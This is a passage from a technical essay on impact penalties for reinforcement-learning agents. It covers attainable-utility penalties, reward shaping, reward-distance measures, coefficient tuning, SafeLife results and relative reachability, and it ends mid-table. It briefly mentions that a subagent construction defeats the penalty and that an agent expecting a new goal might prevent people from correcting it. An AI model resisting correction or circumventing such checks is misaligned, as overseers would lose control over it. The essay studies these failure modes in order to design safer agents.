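The planning version of AUP also has this problem, because it compares values at the ends of two branches. In the Correction gridworld, those values were about 250 and 0 under the function that rewards the agent for running. If we choose Φ = V, the reshaped function gives no reward for running and a large penalty when shutdown becomes unavoidable. Both branches then end with a value of 0. Requiring Φ to be zero at terminal states doesn't prevent this, because V is already zero there. The planning version, which passed all five gridworld tests, is therefore more sensitive to shaping than the model-free version, which failed one.

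### Making the penalty vanish

Klassen and *Reward Shaping* both note that setting Φ = V makes every optimal value zero. Klassen considers this an advantage because it would make learning easy. Neither applies the result to impact penalties, and no published work seems to, though the calculation takes only a few lines.

In the lathe example, where equation 5 has a denominator of 3, the designer can choose the potentials of the two next states freely:

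| Φ with the lathe | Φ after doing nothing | Value with the lathe | Value after doing nothing | Equation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0.67λ |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 2.33λ |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

In the third row, the difference changes from 2 to 7, and other potentials can make it any number. The best policy for R and the denominator are the same in every row.

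With Φ = V in all states, the penalty is zero for every action at every step. The reward for an action is then its shortfall from the best action, which in this example is 0 for delivering the order, −1.2 for buying the lathe and −3 for doing nothing. An agent that uses equation 5 and this version of R behaves exactly like an agent with no penalty, however large λ is.

The penalty for damage to the tools can vanish in the same way if it compares the values of next states. The original auxiliary reward is the share of tools that work. Reshaping with Φ = V replaces it with a single reward of −2, given in the step in which the robot ruins two tools. Both next states then have value 0. The one-step AUP penalty is still 2, because the reshaped Q(s,a) includes the −2.

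Gleave and colleagues encountered a related problem when measuring how much two reward functions differ. One simple method correlates the returns that the two functions give to the same episodes. If episodes can begin in different states, a suitable potential at those states can bring the measured distance arbitrarily close to its minimum of 0 or its maximum of 1. In a task where an agent moves along a line, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two functions that differed only by shaping.

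### A standard form for each reward function

Their solution, called EPIC, first converts each reward function to a standard form and then compares the standard forms. The designer chooses a probability distribution over states and another over actions. For each state s, let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The standard form is

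C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

This is itself shaping, with m as the potential, plus a constant that centres the result. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers m(s) by Φ(s), up to a constant that is the same in all states, so the terms γm(s′) and −m(s) remove exactly what Φ added.

To illustrate, suppose the workshop has only two states, one with all tools intact and one with two tools broken, and give them equal weight:

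| Move | Pay for working tools | Fine for damage | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact to intact | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Intact to broken | 0.8 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Broken to broken | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Broken to intact | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between two standard forms over a chosen distribution of moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation does not depend on the unit, so this step is equivalent to dividing each standard form by its root mean square. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimizing one reward function when the other is correct.

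Skalse, Motwani, Gleave and colleagues (2023) object to that limit in *STARC* because it is proportional to the size of the reward function, which can be very large even when all policies have nearly the same return. An agent could then lose almost everything there was to gain and still be within the limit. They also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically.

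Their own construction, STARC, uses knowledge of how the environment works. In its simplest version, the designer picks any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and computes Vπ(s), the value of following π from s. The standard form replaces each reward with the expectation of

R(s,a,s′) + γVπ(s′) − Vπ(s)

over the states to which action a can lead. Shaping lowers Vπ by Φ just as it lowers V, so Φ cancels. The expectation of the first two terms is the value of taking a and then following π, so this standard form is a difference between two values at the same state, much like the one-step AUP penalty.

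STARC then divides each reward's standard form by its norm, a measure of its size, and takes the distance between the results. The norm can be the square root of the summed squares, or the gap between the best and worst returns any policy can get.

In randomly generated environments with 32 states, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation between distance and lost return was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for STARC with the same norm. STARC did moderately better, but for some purposes it is an advantage that EPIC doesn't depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues designed it that way because an agent may later work in an environment with different rules. They also note that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, since every policy is equally good when all actions have the same effect.

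### What standardizing would do to a penalty

A designer could convert every reward function to a standard form before computing an impact penalty. A penalty on next states would then depend on the choices that define the standard form instead of on Φ.

Take the STARC form with a fixed policy π. The best value attainable under it is V(s) − Vπ(s), the margin by which the best policy beats π. Suppose π ruins two tools with some fixed probability at each step while the workshop is intact and does no damage after that. The penalty on next states for cutting the plate is then:

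| Chance per step that π ruins the tools | Vπ of the intact workshop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 8.18 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |

A natural choice for π is to do nothing, but then the penalty disappears, because doing nothing is also the best policy for this auxiliary function. The EPIC form leaves the difference in value at 2, but the norm depends on how much weight the designer gives each state. With equal weights, the norm is 0.1 and the normalized penalty is 20. If the intact workshop has a weight of 0.9, the norm is 0.06 and the normalized penalty is 33.

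Such choices do less harm for distances between reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that any two STARC distances agree up to constant factors. Their result does not cover penalties computed from the standard forms.

EPIC is also hard to estimate because it needs rewards for moves that may never happen, such as two broken tools becoming whole in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function is inaccurate on moves outside its training data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between cells, but an agent that can only step to neighbouring cells will encounter fewer than 400. They propose a distance that handles missing moves better, and they reject STARC for large problems because value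 functions take too much computation.

That last objection matters less for an impact penalty, since the agent has to learn value functions anyway, though with 30 auxiliary functions it would need to learn 30 more, one Vπ for each. Noise is more worrying. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two functions that differed only by shaping, when the true distance was 0. They suspect this happened because the estimate sums absolute values, so errors add up instead of cancelling. Penalties that use absolute values have the same weakness.

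The gap between the best and worst return seems more useful as a normalizer than as part of a standard form. For a workshop that starts with ten tools, all of which the robot could wreck, the gap is 10. Dividing the one-step AUP penalty by this gap gives 0.2 for cutting the plate, whatever the unit, the zero or the potential. The agent can't change the gap, because the designer computes it for the start of the task. But the penalty shrinks if the worst case is much worse, as it does with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, although here only outcomes that the robot can bring about count. The designer would also have to find the worst possible policy, not just the best.

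### Whether a penalty should ignore shaping

One view is that shaping changes only how a goal is described, so it should not change a penalty. Two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if they differ only by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. This redistribution does not change any values. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) argues similarly that shaping should not change measures of reward quality, because functionally equivalent rewards would then get different scores.

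The argument is hard to resist when the reward function comes from data about people's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on invariance, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined even if there is an unlimited amount of them:

| Data or derived quantity | What stays open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| Q-values | reallocation among an action's outcomes |
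| Choices by someone who picks better actions exponentially more often | the same, plus shaping |
| The set of optimal policies | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable moves |
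| Preferences between gambles over whole histories | the same, plus positive scaling |

They say that an application tolerates the ambiguity of its data if every reward function consistent with the data leads to the same result. By this standard, the one-step AUP penalty can use an auxiliary function learned from a demonstrator's choices, but Equation 5 can't, because the choices don't determine Φ.

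Comparisons of short stretches would determine Φ in principle, because they include single steps. But people may judge a stretch partly by where it ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a person who adds the value of the final state to the rewards along the way. If that person compares single steps, a standard learning method recovers the value function plus a constant instead of the reward function. The learned function then mixes present reward with future prospects, and equation 5 relies on distinguishing them.

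The opposing view is that a designer may intend one particular reward function as written, including when it gives reward. Marklund and colleagues show how much the difference between reward and value can matter. In their example, an agent must pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a large reward. If its reward function mixes in even a little of the value function, the agent can stay in the intermediate state for ever. This supports the view only indirectly because, unlike potential shaping, mixing in value changes the best policy.

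*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers an agent that has to cross a room with lava, where the reward is shaped by the agent's distance from the goal. Halfway across, the potential is −0.5, and it is zero in the lava because the episode ends there. Stepping into the lava therefore earns about 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Lava is never the best choice overall, but the paper predicts more deaths early in training. Reward functions with the same optimal policy can therefore still differ in how they affect learning.

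No penalty in this family could stay the same under every reward change that preserves the best policy. If the designer raises the one-time fine for ruining two tools from 2 to 5, leaving them alone is still best, but the one-step AUP penalty also rises from 2 to 5. That seems right, since the designer uses a larger fine to object more strongly to the damage. Shaping is different because it preserves all comparisons between policies from a given state.

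For equation 5, the disagreement comes from the decision to exempt immediate reward from the penalty. That exemption requires a fixed division between immediate and later reward, but shaping changes the division, as the loan for the lathe does.

Designers might hope to fix the line by allowing rewards to depend only on the current state. The immediate reward then cancels, so

Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅) = γ(E V(s′) − E V(s″)).

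Shaping leaves the left side unchanged, so it also leaves the right side unchanged, as long as the shaped function also depends only on the state. But under this convention, the penalty has no difference in immediate reward to leave out. To give a reward of 3 for delivering an order, the designer has to attach it to the state that follows the delivery, and equation 5 then penalizes the robot for earning it. A penalty cannot both exempt immediate reward and stay the same under shaping, though it can do either one.

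Designers have little reason to want the exemption for auxiliary functions that measure damage, and the one-step difference in Q-values is the better choice there. A designer who wants equation 5 has to treat one written version of R as the intended one, but can still use shaping as a training aid by computing the penalty from the original R, subtracting it, and only then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the corrected reward. This order matters with methods such as the one in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which keeps revising the potential during training. Adding the potential last leaves the best policies for the corrected reward unchanged, whereas every revision would change the penalty if R already contained the potential when the agent computed it.

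## Using a fixed coefficient and no denominator

A designer can avoid the problems of normalizers by not dividing the penalty at all. The corrected reward is then

R(s,a) − λ · |Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)|

with the same λ in every state. The agent has no denominator to move, and the penalty is always defined. Whether it still depends on arbitrary units is determined by which reward function the values come from.

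If they come from the agent's own reward function, the unit takes care of itself. Replacing R by cR + b multiplies the raw penalty P by c, so the corrected reward becomes

cR + b − λcP = c(R − λP) + b.

In a task that never ends, this has the same best policies as before, and λ can stay the same. Equation 5 also uses the agent's own reward, but its denominator turns the penalty into a pure number while the reward keeps its unit. The designer then has to multiply λ by c, so dividing here makes λ depend on c when it didn't before.

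### The coefficient as an exchange rate

If the values come from auxiliary functions, P stays the same when the designer rewrites the primary reward. λ must then change with the primary reward, which is part (b) of the invariance proposition in *Conservative Agency*. Replace R by cR + b and λ by cλ:

cR + b − cλP = c(R − λP) + b.

The right-hand side is again a positive affine transformation of the old corrected reward, so the best policy is unchanged. Turner and colleagues write the proof with a denominator under the penalty, but it also works without one.

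Without a denominator, the scale of the auxiliary rewards also matters. If someone multiplies the auxiliary rewards by d, the designer has to divide λ by d to compensate. If they also multiply the primary reward by c, the coefficient becomes λc/d.

Take the workshop robot with λ = 0.6. Cutting the plate earns 1 and has a raw penalty of 2, so the robot leaves the plate alone. Then a colleague starts counting the primary reward in cents instead of euros, and later the auxiliary reward in percentages instead of shares:

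| Reward for the plate | Raw penalty | λ | Cutting compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.6 | 98.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 60 | −20 |
| 100 | 200 | 60 | −11,900 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.6 | −20 |

In the second row, nobody has reset λ, so the robot ruins the tools. In the fourth row, λ makes the penalty so heavy that the robot would refuse even a plate worth a hundred times as much. In the last row, the two changes of unit cancel, so the original λ is right again.

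A designer can measure the reward's scale once and build it into the coefficient. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) does this for a coefficient that keeps a controller close to a reference policy. Before training, the method draws 16 starting situations, finds the gap between the best and worst estimated action values in each, and takes the median gap. The coefficient is this median times a pure number that the designer tunes. The gap scales with the reward and does not depend on where the reward's zero is set. For a penalty on auxiliary values, the designer would measure one gap for the primary reward and one for the auxiliary reward, then multiply the pure number by their ratio.

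### Penalizing the agent's own prospects

When the penalty uses the agent's own reward, λ doesn't depend on units, but it is less clear what the penalty achieves. Besides the argument about equation 5's total penalty, Shah worked out what happens when the denominator is dropped. Shah assumed a deterministic world, a reward that depends only on the state and a no-op that leaves the state exactly as it is. Doing nothing then keeps the value at V(s), and an action that doesn't lower it earns

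R(s) − λ(V(s′) − V(s)).

Potential shaping gives a short route to the result. Choose the potential Φ = −(λ/γ)V. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then −λV(s′) + (λ/γ)V(s), so

R(s) − λ(V(s′) − V(s)) = R(s) − kV(s) + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], with k = λ(1 − γ)/γ.

The term in brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so the agent behaves as if its reward were R(s) − kV(s), at least among policies that never lower its value. Shah instead summed the rewards along a path and got λ(1 − γ) for the constant, dropping a factor of γ. Either way, the penalty makes states unattractive in proportion to how good they are for R.

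Since V(s) is the present reward plus γ times the value of the best next state s*, we can also write

R(s) − kV(s) = (1 − k)R(s) − kγV(s*).

As k rises, the agent gives less weight to its present reward and more to avoiding good prospects. At k = 1, it gives the present reward no weight. With γ at 0.9, this happens when λ is 9.

The same threshold decides whether the robot will improve its position. Suppose it earns a steady income where it is and can move at any time to a state with a higher income, after which nothing more can be gained. Let G be the difference in value between having the higher income for ever and having the lower one for ever. Moving now instead of never is worth γG. It raises attainable value by only (1 − γ)G, because V already counts the option of moving. The robot therefore moves if

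γG > λ(1 − γ)G,

which is the same as k < 1. G cancels, so the robot makes the same decision about a slightly better drill as about control of the whole city.

If the offer lapses after one step, the penalty for accepting it is λG. G cancels again, so the robot accepts when λ is below γ. It therefore accepts all improvements or none, whereas in a similar one-time choice equation 5 made it refuse small improvements and accept large ones. Dropping the denominator is less perverse, but still no value of λ makes the robot accept a modest gain and refuse an enormous one.

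The strength of the penalty also depends on the discount factor. With λ = 1, k is 0.11 when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Because the penalty compares the values of two different states, a designer can still make it vanish by shaping R with Φ = V.

### Adding value and subtracting it

Marklund and colleagues study the opposite mixture, in which a learned reward function includes some of the value function with a positive sign. They say that a function r̂ mixes r and V to degree β if

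m·r̂ + n = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive m, some number n and some β above 0 and at most 1. Because m and n are free, β doesn't change when someone rescales or shifts r̂. They chose this form because preferences between policies don't depend on unit or zero either. Rescaling r makes no difference, since V then changes by the same factor. Their V sums the amounts by which rewards exceed the long-run average, so a constant added to r cancels as well.

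Shah's R − kV fits this equation only with a negative β, equal to −k/(1 − k). When k is 0.1, β is about −0.11. When k is 1, the equation has no solution, and when k is greater than 1, m would have to be negative.

Whether we add or subtract value matters a good deal in their example of the intermediate state with a reward of −1. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0 before it can enter the intermediate state, and it returns to the common state after collecting the large reward, M. Let M be 20 and let the agent have a 1 in 15 chance per step of leaving the common state, the values used in one of their diagrams. The best policy then earns an average of 1.12 per step. The equations imply that an agent whose reward function contains more than about 13 percent value stays in the intermediate state forever, so it earns −1 per step and never collects M. If we subtract kV instead, the agent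 follows the best policy until k reaches about 0.53, and above that it stays in the common state and earns 0. This passivity is usually a safer mistake than staying in the intermediate state.

### Equal losses from unequal states

With a fixed coefficient λ, a loss of 10 incurs the same penalty wherever it occurs. A drop in value from 12 to 2 incurs a penalty of 10λ, and so does a drop from 1,000 to 990. Dividing each loss by the value of doing nothing would give 0.83λ and 0.01λ.

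Treating equal losses equally suits tools that belong to different people, but not a stock that the workshop draws on. When the auxiliary functions are drawn at random, neither interpretation has much support, because nobody has said what the values stand for. On an interval scale, though, it is still meaningful to say that two losses are equal, but not that one is a larger share of the total.

Absolute differences also remove two of the incentives created by dividing by the value of doing nothing. The robot gains nothing by waiting for the delivery of ninety tools before cutting the plate, since the raw penalty is 2 on either day. It also has no reason to do all its damage at once, because breaking ten tools one at a time has a raw penalty of 1 each, for the same total of 10 as breaking them together, apart from the discounting of later penalties. The penalty for destruction is limited only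 by the value there is to destroy.

Armstrong's subagent still works, however. It made the difference between acting and waiting equal to zero, and zero times any λ is zero.

The main disadvantage, as with a reference action, is that one λ has to suit states and tasks with very different values. Ending an episode has a penalty of 10λ in a workshop with ten tools and 100λ in one with a hundred. A robot that earns 1 for finishing would finish in both only if λ is below 0.01, and the penalty for ruining two tools would then be less than 0.02.

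### The SafeLife experiments

In the largest early test of AUP, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli averaged the differences across the auxiliary functions but did not divide by any value. They used SafeLife, a set of tasks built on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It may also disturb a pattern by walking past, because no cell can come to life or die in the eight squares around it.

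The agent earned reward for maintaining gray cells in marked areas in the "append" tasks and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. Green cells did not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by how much the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode differed from what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added 4 to this score.

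Earlier experiments had drawn a random reward for every state, which is impossible to learn when there are billions of states. The researchers instead let the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to reduce each view of the grid to a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned Q-values for this reward over a million steps, then trained on the corrected reward for 3.9 million steps while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers tested each agent in the eight randomly generated environments it had trained in.

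They compared AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward under AUP | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Append, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Prune | about equal | about 75% |
| Append, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Append, with random sources of yellow cells | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

A simpler penalty on every difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changes by itself, but also to less reward. In the last task, where yellow cells keep appearing, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

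The researchers also varied the final value of λ in the first task:

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty halved the side effects and barely reduced the agent's reward. At 0.5 the agent lost most of its reward, and at 5 it stood still. The useful range is therefore fairly narrow, and its position depends on the autoencoder. If the autoencoder compressed the same views of the grid to numbers twice as large, λ = 0.1 would have the effect that λ = 0.2 has now.

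This matters because the method trains a new autoencoder for each set of environments. According to the paper's appendix, auxiliary rewards aren't comparable between trials, so the same λ may have been strict in one trial and lenient in another. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the first task, where AUP did best. Some of the weaker results on other tasks could come from a mismatch of units, but the experiments don't separate this from differences between the tasks. The experiments also don't test a version with a denominator, so they show that AUP can work without one, but not whether it would work better with one.

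### Starting strict

Without a denominator to standardize the penalty, the designer depends even more on Turner's advice to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In SafeLife, λ started low and increased during training, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty from the start learns only to stand still. This is consistent with Turner's advice, which concerns the λ at which people let a trained agent act.

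Lowering λ is safe only if useful plans become attractive well before catastrophic ones do. Turner worked out when this holds. Let u be a plan's utility, on a scale where the worst plan has 0 and the best has 1, and let I be its impact, the discounted sum of its raw penalties. The agent chooses the plan with the highest u − λI. A plan with more utility and more impact than another overtakes it once λ falls below the ratio

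(difference in utility) / (difference in impact).

Suppose the reasonable plans have utilities between 0.4 and 0.7 and an impact of at most 1, while every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10. When λ is 0.3, the plan with utility 0.7 scores at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent will choose a plan with a utility of at least 0.4. A catastrophic plan scores at most 1 − 10λ, so it can beat doing nothing only if λ is below 0.1. For it to beat a reasonable plan, which scores at least 0.4 − λ, λ must be below 0.067. The safe window for λ therefore runs from 0.067 to 0.3, a factor of 4.5.

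A designer who starts with λ above the window and repeatedly halves it can't skip the window, but dividing by 5 can, for instance by going from 0.31 to 0.062. The calculation gives only the window's width, however. Its position depends on units, so the designer still needs a starting value that is sure to be strict enough. To find one, Turner suggested measuring impact in paperclips, as with ImpactUnit.

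The width depends on the ratio of impacts, here 10:1. This ratio is meaningful for unnormalized differences. In a task that never ends, changing the auxiliary rewards from R to cR + b multiplies every raw penalty, and therefore every plan's impact, by c, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio also needs a fixed zero, which the no-op provides because it has no impact. Adding 5 to every plan's impact wouldn't change the agent's choices, but it would change the ratio from 10:1 to 15:6.

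Dividing each penalty by the value of doing nothing would spoil the ratio. Suppose a reasonable plan loses 2 in a state where doing nothing is worth 10, and a catastrophic plan loses 50 where it is worth 100:

| | Reasonable plan | Catastrophic plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw penalty | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Divided by the value of doing nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, after adding 9 to every reward | 0.02 | 0.26 | 13 |

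With the division, the designer could make the margin look five times as wide by adding a constant.

Turner's condition also explains why a fixed penalty on the agent's own reward works poorly. In the example of the robot that can move to a higher income, both the benefit of moving and its impact are proportional to G. A plan with ten times the impact then also has ten times the utility, so every plan becomes attractive at the same λ and the window has no width. Auxiliary functions can do better because a plan's effect on them need not be proportional to what the agent gains.

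### Letting the coefficient adjust itself

A designer can set a limit on the penalty and let an algorithm find the coefficient λ that enforces it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) do this in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* for agents that must withstand manipulated inputs. They show that existing fixed-weight methods are a special case of a constrained problem, in which the weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, stays constant. Their method updates the multiplier together with the policy.

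Setting a limit on the impact penalty, instead of fixing its coefficient, would remove the dependence on the primary reward's unit. If someone doubles the primary rewards, the multiplier that enforces the same limit also doubles. But the limit is an amount of auxiliary value, so the designer would still have to convert it whenever the auxiliary unit changes.

Overman and Bayati (2026) leave out the scale term in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* because they tune λ anyway, raising it after observed losses and lowering it after safe actions.

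### Deriving the coefficient from uncertainty about the goal

All these methods set the coefficient by observing the agent or its penalty. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) instead derives a coefficient from the reason for having a penalty, which is that the designer may have specified the wrong goal.

They describe a game between a human, who knows the true reward function, and an assistant, which knows only a probability distribution over the possible ones. At each step the human reveals the true function with probability p, and from then on the assistant follows the best policy for it. The assistant can't influence when this happens and must choose how to act until then.

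With probability 1 − p, the assistant remains in the dark at the current step and gets the average reward R̄(s), taken over the distribution. With probability p, it learns the true function R and gets everything attainable under it, V_R(s). So before the revelation it should maximize

(1 − p)R̄(s) + p · E V_R(s)

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ, since each further step in the dark happens only with probability 1 − p. Dividing by 1 − p doesn't change the best policy. Neither does subtracting the value that the assistant would have had at the same step if it had never acted, because it can't change that value any more. If s″ is now the state it would have been in, the result is

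R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · E[V_R(s″) − V_R(s)].

This looks much like AUP with λ = p/(1 − p), a pure number. The units cancel because the primary reward is the average of the same functions that define the penalty, so multiplying them all by the same constant rescales both parts equally. Doubling only one of the functions would still change the result. The arbitrary choice is now the distribution instead of λ, and Turner and colleagues admit that the distribution is hard to specify.

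The coefficient alone says little about how strict the agent is. In this game, a permanent loss counts again at every step until the human reveals the goal, whereas AUP penalizes it once, when it happens. Adding up the repeated penalties with γ at 0.99 gives:

| Average wait for the true goal | p | Coefficient | Total weight on a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
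| 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The coefficient falls by a factor of 100 from top to bottom, but the total weight only halves. A designer who copied 0.01 into AUP would therefore penalize permanent damage about fifty times too weakly.

The derived formula also differs from AUP in rewarding gains, since an assistant that expects a new goal should collect abilities useful for many goals. The paper notes that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it. The game excludes this possibility by assuming that the new goal is always revealed. AUP's absolute value guards against such behavior, but it doesn't follow from the game. Choosing what to compare with and which changes to count remains, in the paper's words, "more of an art than a science".

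The researchers returned to the Options and Damage gridworlds. They let an agent act for ten steps, then revealed a new reward function. The agent's score was the reward collected so far plus the value still attainable under the new function. Over 1,000 random reward functions, the AUP agent beat an agent without a penalty 780 times in Options, by 15.6 on average. In Damage it won only 493 times, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. The test favoured AUP somewhat, because its auxiliary functions came from the same random distribution as the new reward functions.

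They also tried a goal that pays 1 per step at the target and subtracts 2 per step once the side effect has happened. The AUP agent won by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, roughly the discounted total of losing 2 at every step when γ is 0.996. With the signs of that goal reversed, it lost by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage. It had left the crate and the human as they were, so it could still push the crate or bump into the human if the new goal required it.

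The researchers set the coefficient λ to 0.01 in these experiments rather than deriving it from the theory. Because their agent could stay on the goal and collect reward at every step, they also multiplied the primary reward by 1 − γ, or 0.004. By part (b) of the invariance proposition, this is equivalent to keeping the original reward and setting λ to 2.5. An average wait of ten steps would have given a coefficient of 0.11.

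## Measuring reachability on a scale from zero to one

If the penalty has no denominator, its coefficient has to match the unit of the auxiliary rewards. A penalty avoids this problem if it uses a quantity with a fixed unit and zero point, such as a probability. Krakovna and colleagues designed such a penalty, relative reachability, which depends on how easily the agent can still reach other states of the world.

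### One vase and two rooms

They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

reach(x,y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If the agent is already at y, the reachability is 1, and if it can never get there, the reachability is 0. This γ need not be the discount factor for the agent's rewards. It can also equal 1, and reachability is then the highest probability of ever arriving.

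Suppose a robot works in two connected rooms with a vase in the doorway. There are four states, depending on where the robot is and whether the vase is intact. In one step, the robot can stay put, walk past the vase into the other room, or smash the vase from where it stands. Nobody can repair the vase. The robot starts on the left, and γ is 0.9:

| State after one step | To left, intact | To right, intact | To left, broken | To right, broken |
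|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact (did nothing) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Right, intact (walked) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Left, broken (smashed the vase) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The simplest penalty, called unreachability, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, here the state after doing nothing. It is 0.1 for walking and 1 for smashing the vase. Relative reachability instead averages the decreases over all target states y:

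penalty = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(baseline,y) − reach(new state,y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Smashing the vase lowers two reachabilities, by 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9/4 = 0.475. Walking lowers two by 0.1 and 0.09, which gives 0.0475. Increases don't count.

Reachability values can't be rescaled or shifted, because 0 means that the agent can never get to a state and 1 means that it is already there. Reshaping the agent's rewards doesn't change them. The end of a task causes no problem either, since permanently closing a workshop makes all its other states unreachable however the designer scores the tools. The coefficient is then the penalty, in units of primary reward, for losing access to every state.

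### Why unreachability ignores size

Unreachability reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested the effect of this in a small grid environment called Box. As in Options, the agent reaches the goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. The agent can't restore the exact starting state on either route, so both have an unreachability penalty of 1 and it takes the shorter one. Relative reachability distinguishes the two because pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

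They trained a learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each penalty and compared the three familiar baselines: the starting state, never acting, and skipping only the last action. Of the other two environments, Vase poses the same problem as Offset, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. In Sushi, the agent should leave a dish on a similar belt for a customer. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the unwanted one:

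| Environment | No penalty | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | 0 with every baseline | near 1 with every baseline | near 1 with every baseline |
| Sushi | 0.8 | no interference with any baseline | 0 with the starting state, near 1 otherwise | 0 with the starting state, near 1 otherwise |
| Vase, with γ at 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 compared with never acting, good otherwise | 0 compared with never acting, good otherwise | usually fails compared with never acting, good otherwise |

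The result for unreachability in Sushi is less impressive than it looks. The starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so when that state is the baseline, the penalty is always 1 and has no influence on the agent.

In Box, no coefficient can make unreachability work, because multiplying two equal penalties by the same number leaves them equal. The researchers tried eight coefficients between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one for each penalty in each environment, so the experiments don't show whether one coefficient would suit several environments for the measures that do work. A common scale from 0 to 1 should reduce the need for such retuning, but they didn't test this.

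### Ten tools and 1,024 states

Relative reachability increases with the size of an effect, but not in proportion. Take the workshop with ten tools, ignore everything else in it, and suppose that the robot can ruin any tool but repair none. Each tool either works or doesn't, so there are 1,024 states. With γ at 1, ruining one tool makes half of them unreachable, because that tool works in half of them. Ruining a second tool removes half of what is left:

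| Tools ruined | Total penalty | Penalty for the last tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Cutting the steel plate, which ruins two tools, therefore incurs a penalty of 0.75. The total penalty is the same whether the robot ruins the tools together or one by one, unlike when the designer divided by the value of doing nothing. But a robot that has already ruined four tools incurs a further penalty of only 0.06 for ruining the other six, so the penalty gives it little reason to spare them.

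A designer who wants to treat all tools alike could count ten targets, such as "the saw works" and "the drill works", instead of 1,024 complete states. Each tool would then contribute 0.1. Both versions use the same probabilities and differ only in what the designer counts.

### Splitting one state into ten

The average gives every state the same weight, so it depends on how finely the designer divides the world. Go back to the two rooms, with γ at 1. Smashing the vase makes two of the four states unreachable. Now suppose a camera in the left room distinguishes ten directions in which the vase can face, and the robot can turn it freely. The single state "left, intact" becomes ten states. Alternatively, the camera could distinguish ten spots to which the robot can sweep the shards:

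| Description of the rooms | States lost by smashing | All states | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
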